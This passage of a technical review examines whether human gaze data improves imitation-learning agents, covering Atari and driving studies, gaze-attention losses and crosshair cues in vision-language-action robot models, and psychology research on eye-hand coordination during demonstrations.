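| Human and automated drives, driving and gaze losses | 9.61 |
| Automated drives with synthetic gaze, both losses | 10.76 |

The fairest comparison is between the networks that scored 7.81 and 9.61, which trained on the same drives and differed only in the gaze loss. The gain is 23% in relative terms but only 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, and both networks drove badly. Biswas and colleagues say that newer networks do better but need about a hundred times as much data. The table gives one score per method and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the gain could be partly luck. The score of 0.42 came from training a network only to respond to the right places,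 with nothing to maintain its driving.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where synthetic gaze scored higher than real gaze. The training drives also differed, so the comparison is not clean. The synthetic gaze came from a simple program that usually chose the highest-ranked object present in the simulator and stayed on it for a while. The vehicle in front, pedestrians and stop signs ranked highest. The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from pointing the network towards the right kinds of object, which doesn't require a record of what a particular driver was thinking. However, the program needs to know exactly where every object is, and only a simulator can supply that so accurately.

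Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL in the same simulator. From a benchmark of 44 driving tasks, they chose a diverse set of ten with the highest potential for causal confusion and recorded 20 demonstrations of each, 71 minutes in total. GABRIL scored 8.2 points higher than plain cloning on routes from the training data and 8.5 points higher on new combinations of route, weather and lighting. The contrastive method of Biswas and colleagues came second, although in the Atari comparison it had gained only 1.3% on clean frames and 0.6% on frames with the action printed on them.

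The driving evidence for GABRIL is weaker than the Atari evidence. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one network for each method and selected the tasks most likely to show a benefit. They left out OREO because it trained too slowly, so they didn't compare GABRIL with the strongest gaze-free method in driving. The abstract's figure of 76% for driving again compares improvements with each other. The best gaze weight $\lambda$ was 10 in Atari and 0.0001 in driving. Some of this difference comes from the different scales of the losses, but anyone using GABRIL on a new task will probably need to search for the weight again.

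### Recent driving research

Some driving research from 2026 has moved from gaze maps towards marking specific objects. *From Scene to Object*, a paper on predicting where drivers look, points out that a gaze map of a whole scene lacks the detail about individual objects needed to link it to a written description.

*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded gaze to train a model that predicts where drivers look, but uses human judgements for the model that plans the car's path. In 13.1% of the training scenes, an annotator marked the object that mattered most for the driving decision, with software suggesting candidates. The planning model learns to name that object and locate it in the image before it writes out its plan.

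On a benchmark with a maximum score of 100, this model scored 88.9, compared with 87.6 for a model that reasoned only in text. When the model wrote the object's position as ordinary text coordinates, it scored 88.2 to 88.3, so roughly half of the gain required only the annotations, not the special way of pointing to the image. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 91.1 and the model that reasoned only in text scored 90.2.

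These results provide little evidence about causal confusion. The benchmark scores a four-second plan against a recorded scene, so the model's mistakes never change what it sees next. A model that brakes only because it is already braking could therefore score well. Liu and colleagues also did not add any misleading cues. But their approach avoids one weakness of gaze, because an annotator can leave out a glance at a billboard and mark a car that the driver noticed only in peripheral vision.

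### Cues that are spread over time

Gaze can help an agent ignore a misleading cue only if the demonstrator did not look at it, but demonstrators often do. A policy that receives several frames can work out the last action from how the car or paddle has moved, even when no number on the screen shows it, and may then just repeat that action. Researchers call this the copycat problem. In Breakout, the player watches the ball and sometimes the paddle, so a gaze map may highlight the paddle, whose movement reveals the last action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL is not designed to address this problem.

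The car that fails to restart at a green light may be relying on the wrong cue. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier work in which the training data contained many frames of a stationary car. The network learned that a car at low speed does not accelerate, so the car stayed still after the light changed. A driver's gaze on the traffic light indicates that the light matters, but not that the car's current speed is a poor reason to keep waiting.

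The usual remedies do not use gaze. During training, a method by Bansal and colleagues randomly hides the inputs that reveal past actions, but de Haan and colleagues, who describe it, got better results with their own approach. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) takes its main training targets from what the car's perception system detects and relies less on the human driver's path, which can contain errors and habits.

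The order in which a driver looks at things might help too. If a driver looks from the car in front to the traffic light and then pulls away, the light changing is a likely reason. GABRIL's mask loses this information because it gives a look two frames before the action the same weight as a look two frames after it. Saran and Short likewise use gaze one game state at a time, and suggest future work on its connections over time.

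## Gaze supervision in robots that follow instructions

The Atari agents had to learn from images alone which objects mattered. A vision-language-action model also receives an instruction, such as "pick up the cup and place it on the plate", which often names the objects. Gaze could still help, because the model has to find the cup in the image, and the instruction usually doesn't specify which part of the cup to grasp.

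### From patches to a gaze loss

The model turns the words of the instruction and the patches of each camera image, typically 16 × 16 of them, into tokens. Every token has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers. Attention in these models means that the better one token's query matches another's key, the more the first token draws on the second.

In the method of Pani and Yang, a learned projection condenses the whole instruction into one query $q$. If $k_j$ is the key of patch $j$ and $d$ is the length of the lists, the attention on that patch is

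$$S_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

The 256 values add up to 1, and so do the sums of the gaze map within each patch, $G_j$. The training loss compares the two:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_j G_j \ln\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The second term is the same KL divergence as in CGL, with attention in place of the activation map. Suppose the operator's gaze covers four patches evenly while the model attends to all 256 equally. The divergence is then $\ln 64$, or about 4.2. This adds 0.004 to the loss when $\lambda = 0.001$ and 42 when $\lambda = 10$.

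The loss acts on a summary of the instruction. It does not directly constrain the attention of individual words or of the tokens that produce the robot's movements.

### GazeAct

Pani and colleagues built GazeAct to provide real gaze data for this loss. Twenty people each performed 40 tasks 15 times, for 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours. The tasks come from homes, hospitals, kitchens, laboratories and sports.

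The operators controlled a two-armed robot while watching its camera feed on a screen. The 300 Hz eye tracker therefore recorded each gaze point as a position in the robot's camera image, so the point did not need to be converted from the operator's view of the room. However, working through a screen may change where people look.

Operators saw the view from one camera at a time and could switch between a fixed camera above the table and one on each wrist. The policy receives all three views, so Pani and colleagues had to work out where a gaze point in one view would fall in the others. They used depth measurements to find the point's position in space, then projected that position into the other views. Errors in depth or calibration can shift the result, so software also matched small visual details between the two images to correct the point.

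On 300 frames that an annotator marked by hand, the average error was 1.36 patches, compared with 2.57 for geometry alone. On a 16 × 16 grid, 1.36 patches is about 8.5% of the image's width, which is accurate enough to find a bowl but perhaps not a button.

The transfer often fails, for example when an arm blocks the view. On five representative tasks, it worked for 79.4% of left-wrist targets and 71.0% of right-wrist targets. When it fails, the method trains attention towards the centre of the image. This is an odd choice, because in Pani and colleagues' own tests the policy got worse when central targets replaced gaze altogether. The centre may be a better guess for a wrist camera, which moves with the gripper, but leaving out the loss on those frames seems safer.

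They tested the loss on 18 tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, an existing vision-language-action model. They ran 100 trials of each policy on each task, half of them in the ordinary set-up. For the other half, they moved the objects, changed how nearby things looked or added distractors.

| Trials | Without gaze | With gaze loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Changed scene | 40.3% | 50.3% |
| All | 48.1% | 58.6% |

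Success rose on all 18 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. The gains ranged from 25 points for placing a cup on a plate to 3 for hitting a nail with a hammer. The two policies' 95% confidence intervals overlap on every task except the cup and plate, so the ranking of the other tasks is uncertain. Pani and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is also unclear how much the results would change if they retrained the policies.

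Gaze improved performance about as much in changed scenes (10 points) as in ordinary ones (11 points), so it did not reduce the drop in performance when the scene changed. Pani and colleagues also say that gaze helps most when a task depends on small objects or exact contact points. The results fit this only loosely, since a nail is a small target and placing a test tube on a stand improved by only 4 points.

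The loss also helped OpenVLA, a model with a different design. On six of the tasks, its average success rate rose from 45.2% to 55.7%, compared with a rise from 51.0% to 66.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must find a bowl by its position, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. The gaze data came from people who watched recordings of the demonstrations, not from the demonstrators. The baseline is also low. Pani and Yang's policy without gaze had scored 85.9% on the same benchmark, and *FocusVLA* (2026), which changes how the model uses visual information and needs no gaze, reports 99.6%.

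A missing camera view may explain the low baseline. When Pani and Yang blanked out one camera, their policy without gaze fell to 56.3%, and its scores for the ten bowl positions were all within two points of GazeAct's baseline, an unusually close match for separately trained policies. Either way, a gain from 58% to 70% shows little about how much gaze would help a model that already succeeds nearly every time.

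### Training with synthetic gaze

Pani and Yang published the same loss in March 2026, seven months before GazeAct, using predicted gaze. Their predictor, GLC, was trained on first-person videos with recorded gaze. They averaged the predicted maps over neighbouring frames, weighting the current frame most, and trained $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$.

Average success on four sets of LIBERO tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. The gain was smaller on two tasks in another simulator (43.8% to 48.2%) and with OpenVLA on LIBERO (68.5% to 74.2%). On three real-robot tasks, average success rose from 42% to 52%.

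On LIBERO-Spatial, gaze supervision seems to have fixed a few specific failures and had little effect on the rest. Most of the gain in success rate, from 85.9% to 95.5%, came from two of the ten bowl positions. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate, and from 70.3% to 100% when it was on a wooden cabinet. Four positions showed no change, and two got worse. With the bowl in the cabinet drawer, for example, success fell from 80% to 73.3%.

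The predictor in this method receives images but no instruction, which is a weakness. Pani and Yang reply that it works on short clips, where the movement shows what the task is. In their example, the predicted gaze differs between "pick up the alphabet soup" and "pick up the BBQ sauce" although the scenes look alike. This should work once the arm is heading for one of the objects. Before that, the predictor has little information about which object the instruction refers to, and this is when the robot most needs it.

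The gaze loss shifted the model's attention toward the predicted gaze. The ten patches with the most attention contained 51% of the predicted gaze on average, up from 19%.

### The weight of the loss

Both papers tried the same three values of $\lambda$. The GazeAct results are for six real-robot tasks.

| Weight $\lambda$ | GazeAct, recorded gaze | LIBERO, predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze loss) | 59.5% | 82.0% |
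| 0.001 | 73.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 41.6% |

Increasing the value tenfold, from the best setting of 0.001 to 0.01, removed the entire gain in both experiments. Nobody tested values below 0.001 or between these two, so an untested value might work somewhat better. But the useful range is narrow, and someone who tried only 0.01 would have concluded that gaze doesn't help.

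The result at $\lambda = 10$ is less surprising, since the gaze term is then probably much larger than the action loss. Pani and colleagues conclude that gaze works best as a soft hint. This makes sense because an operator may look only at the cup while the robot also needs to track the table's edge and its other arm.

The value of 0.001 had already done best in the other paper's simulations, so the GazeAct result was probably not just the luckiest of three tuning attempts.

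### What the loss points to

The same papers also changed the target of the loss. A uniform target gives every patch an equal share, and a central target favours the middle of the image. DeepGaze, another gaze predictor, works on single images.

| Target | GazeAct, six real tasks | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze loss | 59.5% | 85.9% |
| Uniform | 49.5% | 57.1% |
| Central | 55.5% | – |
| DeepGaze | – | 86.3% |
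| GLC, off the shelf | 67.2% | 95.5% |
| GLC, tuned on viewers' gaze | – | 94.8% |
| Operators' recorded gaze | 73.5% | – |

Uniform and central targets did worse than no gaze loss, so the benefit depends on where the loss directs the model's attention. DeepGaze made almost no difference on LIBERO-Spatial, while GLC worked much better. Unlike DeepGaze, GLC uses several frames and learned from people who were doing things with their hands, and either difference could explain the gap.

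GLC provided over half of the gain on the real-robot tasks, but it learned from recorded gaze, so human gaze is still necessary. The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from regularities in how people look at objects they handle, which a model can learn once and reuse.

The remaining 6.3 points are the best evidence for recording the operators' own gaze. Recorded gaze beat GLC on all six tasks, by 4 to 10 points. However, GLC had not been adapted to these cameras or tasks, and a better predictor might close the gap. The LIBERO test is evidence against recording, because tuning GLC on the gaze of people who watched the simulated tasks did not improve the result (94.8% against 95.5%). But that test left little room for improvement, and those people were only watching.

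Pani and colleagues did not compare gaze with targets that mark the relevant objects directly, which would be a stronger baseline. *GuidedVLA* (2026) trains some of the model's attention towards the object to grasp or its destination, using masks that other vision models produce automatically. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) applies a KL loss to models that answer questions about images, with ordinary box or point labels as targets. If masks of the cup and the plate worked as well as gaze, there would be little reason to buy an eye tracker for these tasks.

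### The same loss in models that describe video

The method began with vision-language models, which take images and produce text. In *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025), five such models received five seconds of first-person video and predicted what the camera wearer would do in the next two seconds. The score measured how close the prediction was in meaning to a description by GPT-4V, with 1 as a perfect match. Training with the wearers' recorded gaze raised the score by 0.089 to 0.105, for example from 0.653 to 0.751 for the model OpenFlamingo. The gain came from the gaze rather than from the attention block that the method adds, because OpenFlamingo scored only 0.632 when trained with the block but without gaze.

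This version reverses the KL divergence, so each term is $S_j \ln(S_j/G_j)$. It heavily penalises attention to patches where nobody looked, but hardly penalises ignoring some patches where people did look. With a gaze map of (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), putting all the attention on the first patch gives a loss of only $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.36. CGL's version would heavily penalise this for missing the second patch.

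The best weight among those tested was 100, which is 100,000 times the best weight for robots. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the models, losses and tasks differ, but the best weight for one kind of model is clearly no guide to the best for another.

Even small changes to the task can matter. In *Gaze-Regularized VLMs for Ego-Centric Behavior Understanding*, Pani and Yang (2026) also asked a model to describe what was happening in a single image. A weight of 10 raised its score from 0.690 to 0.702, but a weight of 100 lowered it to 0.684.

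In the same paper, the score for predicting the next two seconds was 0.783 with the wearer's actual gaze as an input at test time and 0.751 without it, so about three-quarters of the gain over the 0.653 baseline needed no eye tracker after training. Both papers report the same scores of 0.653 and 0.751, so they probably describe the same experiment and should not count as two confirmations.

### An independent test

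All these results for the gaze loss come from one laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. The clearest independent test is in *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Tsinghua University and a robotics company. The group recorded operators' gaze with a virtual-reality headset during 1,200 demonstrations of six two-armed tasks, then trained $\pi_0$ with Pani and Yang's loss, using the recorded gaze and the original weight.

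Zhou and colleagues also tested their own method, which draws a small cyan crosshair on the image at the gaze point. During training, the crosshair marks the operator's recorded gaze. At deployment, a small network predicts the gaze point from the last three frames and the instruction. The table shows success over 50 trials.

| Task | No gaze | Gaze loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of the named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
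| Stack cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a toilet roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

The gaze loss helped on four tasks and hurt on two. The average gain was 7 percentage points, or 21 extra successes in 300 trials. If gaze made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in about 6% of such experiments. When one policy learned all six tasks, it succeeded in 29.2% of trials with the gaze loss and 20.8% without, over 120 trials each. These results support the loss only weakly, whereas Pani and colleagues found an improvement on every task.

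Zhou and colleagues trained each policy once, did not search for a better weight, and were testing the loss as a rival to their own method. The loss might have done better with tuning, since the useful range of weights was narrow in the earlier experiments. But anyone who adopts it will face the same tuning problem, and each extra setting requires hours of trials on a real robot.

The loss might also act on the wrong layer. Pani and Yang apply it to the last layer that combines vision and language because they think it holds the most complete information. But Zhou and colleagues found that in $\pi_0$, attention in the last few of the 18 layers collapses onto a few tokens regardless of the image, and that the middle layers produce the most meaningful attention maps. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) also reports the clearest patterns in middle layers, and *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that the link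 between attention and relevant objects does not simply strengthen with depth.

Pani and Yang tested one alternative, applying the loss to the average attention of all layers. This gave 87.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 95.5% for the last layer alone. They did not test the middle layers alone, which would be the natural next experiment.

### Why the crosshair did better

The crosshair more than doubled average success with the same demonstrations and gaze data. It gives the policy a cue in every frame, including at deployment, whereas the gaze loss guides the policy only during training. When Zhou and colleagues removed the crosshair from the bowl-stacking policy at deployment, success fell from 72% to 58%, about the same success rate as with the gaze loss. With 50 trials per condition, that drop could be due to chance. Removing the crosshair also gives the policy images unlike those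 it trained on, which could itself lower success.

The crosshair again requires a gaze predictor at deployment. This adds only 3.8 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 70 for the policy. The predictor was off by about 10 pixels on average in a 224-pixel image, less than the length of the crosshair's arms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied the predictor's large or confident errors.

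They also used the ball-catching task to test whether the crosshair has to come from human gaze. A crosshair on the ball's current position gave 12% success, no better than a random crosshair (10%) or none (14%). Placing it where a simple motion model predicted the ball would be about half a second later gave 38%, and placing it at the predicted gaze position gave 52%. The crosshair therefore helped when it marked where the ball was going rather than where it was. Predicted gaze beat the motion model by only seven catches in 50, so its advantage is uncertain. A rolling ball is also an unusual case because its future position is easy to calculate, whereas no such formula exists for which dish to clear next.

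### Live gaze at deployment

The methods described so far use gaze to teach a robot a task in advance. *Gaze2Act* uses it to tell a trained robot which object the user means, and *GazeVLA* (2026) treats a gaze point in the image as the person's intention.

A Gaze2Act user wears eye-tracking glasses, looks at an object and speaks a keyword. Software outlines the object in the view from the glasses, then searches the robot's view for the object with the most similar visual features. The policy receives an image with that object outlined, along with a token that encodes the object's position and appearance. If the task depends on a particular part, such as a hammer's handle, the software also adds a bright spot there. The system tracks the object until the next keyword, so the user can look away.

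Gaze2Act averaged 83.5% success on 15 tasks with a humanoid robot, with 50 trials per task for each method. The same base model with only a written instruction averaged 23.2%, and the best of the methods that locate objects from the instruction averaged 41.5%. When the user switched to a different object partway through a movement, Gaze2Act succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 for the better of the two other methods tested.

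These gains are much larger than those from a gaze loss, but they measure the benefit of having the user point out the right object. The other methods have to find it from a description such as "the cream bun". The advantage disappeared when a description was enough. In the task of handing over one of several similar cups, one language-based method succeeded in 94% of trials and Gaze2Act in 92%.

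The training data didn't include the demonstrators' gaze either. Annotators marked the fixation points on the recordings afterwards, so these results don't show whether a robot learns better when it knows where its teacher looked. They do show that outlining the intended object helps a great deal, and that a glance and a keyword are a workable way to request the outline. A tap on a screen would give the robot much the same information but would require a free hand.

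## Whether a demonstrator's gaze reveals the target of an action

A user of *Gaze2Act* looks at an object deliberately to tell the robot which one to handle, whereas a demonstrator usually just does the task while an eye tracker records where they look. The demonstrator's gaze can reveal the target of an action if people mostly look at what they are about to handle, and if a program can distinguish those looks from the others. Psychologists studied the first condition before robot researchers did, and the evidence for it is good when people work with their own hands.

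### Eyes ahead of the hands

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) recorded three people making tea. Each wore a head-mounted camera that filmed the scene and one eye, showing where they were looking to within about 1°. The participants had seen the kitchen once, but had to search for the kettle, teapot and other items because the researchers had since moved them.

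The researchers divided the sessions into 137 actions, each involving one object or occasionally two, such as lifting the kettle or turning on the tap. On average, the eyes reached an object 0.56 seconds before the hands began to act on it, and moved to the next object 0.61 seconds before the hands finished. During an action, fewer than 5% of fixations fell on anything irrelevant to it.

The half-second lead is only an average. Its standard deviation was between 0.57 and 0.97 seconds, depending on the person, so in some actions the hands must have started first. *Coordinating Vision and Action* found that the timing also differs between making tea and making a sandwich. To find the look that guided an action, a program would therefore do better to check what the person looked at over the previous second or so than to go back exactly half a second in the recording.

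*Eye movements in natural behavior* (Hayhoe and Ballard, 2005) describes a more controlled experiment by Johansson and colleagues. Participants picked up a bar by one end, steered it around an obstacle and pressed a switch with the other end. They looked at the place where their fingers would grip the bar, then often at the edge of the obstacle, then at the switch. They never looked at their hand or at the bar as it moved. Their gaze typically left the grip point shortly before their fingers touched it.

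Participants looked at the grip point and the switch in almost every trial, but they sometimes didn't look at the obstacle, which they still had to avoid. When they had to keep their eyes on a fixed light, they could still do the task fairly well, although the bar hit the obstacle in 14% of trials, compared with none when they could move their eyes freely. Peripheral vision and memory were therefore usually good enough, and a gaze map that left out the obstacle would miss something that mattered to the task.

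People also look ahead when they watch someone else act. Flanagan Lab's *Gaze behaviour during action observation* summarises a 2003 experiment by Flanagan and Johansson in which participants stacked blocks, watched another person stack them, and watched blocks move without seeing who moved them. When participants stacked the blocks or watched someone do it, their gaze reached each grasp and landing site before the hand did, and left at about the same time as the hand. When they could not see the person, their gaze often followed the moving block instead.

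This makes it more plausible that gaze from people who watch recorded demonstrations can help train a robot, as it did in the LIBERO-Spatial experiment. But as Rotman, Troje and colleagues (2006) point out in *Eye Movements When Observing Predictable and Unpredictable Actions*, the task was predictable, so the watchers could tell what was coming. They were not planning to move anything themselves, so their gaze showed where they expected the next action to happen. That is usually, but not always, where a demonstrator intends to act.

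Even in simple tasks, people do not look at the current target all the time. *Gaze and Movement Assessment (GaMA)* measured this in two groups of people moving a box of pasta. During the first reach, one group looked at the current target 43% of the time on average and the other 49%. Over the next nine phases of the task, the averages ranged from 66% to 94%. A single gaze sample would therefore usually identify the target in these later phases, but less than half the time during the first reach.

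### What a look is for

Land and colleagues identified four functions of fixations: locating an object for later use, directing the hand to a place, guiding two objects together, such as a kettle and its lid, and checking something, such as the water level. They examined 80 fixations that one man made while he filled a kettle and switched it on. They could confidently assign 32 to one of the four functions and loosely linked about 25 others to the objects in use. In most of the rest, he seemed to be exploring parts of objects that he was not using at that moment.

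These jobs matter for a learning agent because people sometimes look away from the object they are handling. While filling the kettle, the man kept his hand on the cold tap and adjusted the flow several times, but for about ten seconds he looked only at the stream of water. A gaze map would mark the water, which would help a robot learn when to turn the tap off but not where to put its hand. Later, he lifted the lid off the teapot while looking around the room for something else.

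While people are still searching, they may look at objects that turn out not to be the target. *Very Slow Search and Reach* reports that people began to move their hand before they had found the target. The hand seldom moved straight towards the place they were looking at, and tended to move towards places they would look at later. During the search, the direction of the hand was a better clue than gaze to where they expected to find the target.

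Even when a person looks at the right object, their gaze does not reveal what information they are taking from it. Hayhoe and Ballard warn that a fixation does not identify the mental event that led to it, even though that event may reliably lead to that fixation. They cite an experiment by Triesch and colleagues in which people sorted virtual bricks of two heights onto two conveyor belts. Under one rule, height did not matter. Under another, it determined which bricks to pick up first, and under a third it also determined which belt to put them on.

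On some trials, the brick changed height while the person was carrying it. People rarely noticed the change when height was irrelevant to the task. They noticed it less often when they needed height only to choose a brick than when they also needed it to place the brick. Some people missed the change even while looking straight at the brick.

A robot learning from such a demonstration could therefore use gaze to identify the brick, but not to learn that the brick's height mattered. To learn that, it would need demonstrations in which bricks of different heights go to different places, just as it would without gaze data.

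### Guessing the task from eye movements

The best-known evidence that gaze depends on a person's task comes from the Russian scientist Alfred Yarbus. More than 50 years ago, he recorded someone looking at a painting by Ilya Repin under different instructions, and the patterns of gaze were very different. But working out the instruction from gaze is a different problem from predicting gaze from the instruction, because several instructions can lead to similar patterns.

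Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested in 2012 whether eye movements reveal a viewer's task. They showed people photographs for ten seconds each and gave them one of four tasks, such as memorising the picture or judging how wealthy the people in it were. A computer classifier could use the eye movements to identify the photograph and the viewer with above-chance accuracy, but not the task. Human judges who looked at the eye movements could not identify the task either.

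In 2014, Borji and Itti reanalysed the same data with a different classifier and identified which of four tasks a viewer was doing 34% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They also recorded new viewers answering Yarbus's seven questions about a set of pictures, and identified the question 24% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Gaze therefore contains some information about the task, contrary to the earlier conclusion, but the classifier was wrong far too often for a robot to rely on it.

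The dispute is less damaging to the use of gaze in demonstrations than to its use in studies of picture viewing. Someone judging a stranger's wealth from a photograph could look at the clothes, the furniture or the face, and nothing else they do shows which of these they used. Hayhoe and Ballard argue that eye movements are much easier to interpret when someone performs a visible task, because the researcher can compare each look with the action that goes with it. A person about to pick up a cup has to locate it, and looking at it is the easiest way.

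That argument works better for targets than for goals. In the tea-making recordings, a large eye movement usually marked a switch between objects. But Land and colleagues found no distinctive gaze or hand movements when a person finished a larger step, such as filling the kettle, and began another.

### Gaze during robot demonstrations

Saran and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating a task to a robot. In video demonstrations, the person did the task in front of the robot's camera. In kinesthetic teaching, the person moved the robot's arm through the task by hand. They recruited ten people who had worked with a robot arm and ten who had not. Besides placing the ladle, the participants poured pasta from a green cup into a red bowl and from a yellow cup into a blue one.

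In the video demonstrations of pouring, gaze matched the object or container relevant to each action (reaching, grasping, carrying or pouring) at least 75% of the time for experts and at least 70% for novices. With four containers on the table, random looks would have matched much less often.

These figures show that gaze follows the target, but not how much gaze adds to the rest of the recording. The researchers had already marked where each action began and ended. Everyone also poured from the same cups into the same bowls in the same order, so a program that knew the order could have identified every target without gaze data.

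During kinesthetic teaching, people often glanced at the robot's gripper between looks at the objects. Across all the pouring demonstrations, kinesthetic teaching had 12 times as many gaze switches between objects as the video demonstrations. This total greatly overstates the difference in how often people shifted their gaze, because kinesthetic teaching took much longer. Over both tasks, Saran and colleagues had about 124 minutes of kinesthetic teaching and 27 minutes of video demonstrations. If the ratio was similar for pouring, gaze switched about 2.6 times as often per minute. Saran and colleagues also say that individual video demonstrations lasted up to about 25 seconds and kinesthetic ones two to seven minutes, which would make the difference in rate even smaller.

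Saran and colleagues also say that novices looked at the gripper more than experts did, probably because the novices found the arm harder to move. The averages differed in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant in either task (p = 0.813 for pouring and 0.178 for placing the ladle). Both groups looked longer at the relevant objects than at the gripper.

The ladle task is a better test of whether gaze adds information, because the movement fits both instructions. Demonstrators looked longer at the object named in the instruction, by a statistically significant margin, in video demonstrations and when novices moved the arm, but Saran and colleagues do not report a significant difference for experts who moved it. They also compare averages rather than reporting how often gaze would identify the right object in a single demonstration, which is the figure a robot would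 need.

The instructions may have affected the result. Someone who has just been told to put the ladle to the left of the red plate may look at the plate partly because they have heard it mentioned. In ordinary demonstrations, people choose their own reference object, often without putting it into words. A fairer test would let participants decide where to put the ladle and ask them afterwards which object they had used as a reference.

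Gaze was a weak guide to where one step ended and the next began, because people usually looked most at the same object before and after the boundary. In kinesthetic teaching, participants marked points along the movement, and Saran and colleagues compared the object people looked at most in the three seconds before each point with the one they looked at most in the three seconds after. For experts, the object changed at 28% of the points between different actions and 16% of the points within a single action. For novices, the figures were 25% and 19%.

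Adding gaze to networks that label each video frame with the current step also had an uneven effect. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.9% for one type of network on video demonstrations. In the other three comparisons, it rose by only 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

### When the controls need watching

One would expect demonstrators to look at the gripper, since it is an unfamiliar tool to them. Flanagan Lab's *Eye-hand coordination during motor learning* describes people learning to steer a cursor to a series of targets. At first, their eyes followed the cursor. As they improved, their gaze began to move ahead to the target but sometimes jumped back, and after a lot of practice it went directly from one target to the next.

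Artificial hands have a similar effect. In *Visuomotor behaviours when using a myoelectric prosthesis*, people reached for a carton with their own hand and later with a prosthesis. Their gaze moved between different areas more than four times as often in the first session with the prosthesis as with their own hand. These shifts became less frequent with practice, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

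Robot demonstrations often use equipment that is at least as awkward. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, a study by researchers at Toyota and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, measured how this equipment changes gaze. Sixteen people picked up a fork or a spoon and placed it in a cup or on one of two knife rests. Eight used the first four set-ups in the table. The other eight did the task naturally and with each of the two headset views.

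| Set-up | How the person did the task |
|---|---|
| Natural | With bare hands |
| Hand-held gripper | With a robot's gripper held in the hand |
| Leader arm | By moving a robot arm that picked up the object itself |
| Leader-follower | By moving one arm while a second arm, further away, copied it |
| Headset, own viewpoint | With bare hands, seen through a camera near the eyes |
| Headset, top-down | With bare hands, seen through a camera above the table |

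The researchers marked the positions of the gaze point $g_t$, the relevant object $o_t$ and the hand or gripper $e_t$ in each video frame. The relevant object was the fork or spoon during picking and its destination during placing. For an episode $k$ with $T_k$ frames, they then calculated

$$b_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_t \lVert g_t-o_t\rVert < \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_t \lVert g_t-e_t\rVert \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

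The goal-to-control gaze ratio is the share of a person's episodes in which their gaze was, on average, closer to the object than to the hand or gripper.

This measure is simple, but it ignores the size of the difference. An episode with average gaze distances of 40 pixels from the cup and 50 from the gripper counts the same as one with distances of 5 and 200. The measure also can't distinguish a look at the gripper from a look at the fork it is holding. People often look back and forth between two objects when fitting them together, so some of the looks counted as monitoring the controls during placing are probably ones people would also make when using their own hands.

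The leader-follower system had the clearest effect. Its ratio was significantly lower than in the other three set-ups of that comparison during picking, and lower than in the natural and leader-arm set-ups during placing, also significantly. This makes sense because the operator has to watch the distant gripper, unable to feel what it is touching, and because the arm copies the operator's movement after a delay.

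For the headsets, the researchers report only one significant difference between set-ups, which is that the top-down view had a lower ratio than the view from near the eyes. Looking through a headset may therefore matter less than seeing the task from an unfamiliar angle.

The ratio rose when participants were told to look at the fork or spoon while picking it up, and at its destination while placing it. The researchers suggest using such instructions to offset the effect of the equipment. But participants always did the task without the instruction first, so some of the increase could have come from practice. When people are told where to look, where they look partly reflects the instruction, and the researcher has to know the important objects in advance. In the headset comparison, the instruction also made the task feel more demanding.

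### Effects on a trained robot

The Toyota researchers then tested whether these differences in gaze affect what a robot learns. They chose one task, putting the pink fork in the green cup, because the equipment had clearly affected gaze during it. All the policies learned from the same leader-follower demonstrations and differed only in the source of their gaze data.

For each of four set-ups, the researchers trained a separate gaze predictor on that set-up's recordings, then used it to estimate gaze in the leader-follower demonstrations. They kept the area within 30 pixels of the predicted gaze point clear and blended the rest of the image increasingly with fractal patterns. The policy trained on these altered images, but during testing it received ordinary camera images and the robot's joint positions.

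They tested picking and placing separately, with 16 trials for each number in the table. The distractors were extra objects that had not been in the training scenes.

| Source of gaze | Pick | Place | Pick, distractors | Place, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Natural | 75.0% | 100% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
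| Leader arm | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Leader-follower | 0% | 18.8% | 0% | 18.8% |

Natural gaze raised picking success in familiar scenes from 7 trials (43.8%) to 12 (75.0%). If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger with distractors, where success rose from 3 trials to 11, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. The fall from 7 successes to none with leader-follower gaze is also unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. These calculations do not include differences that could arise from retraining the same policy.

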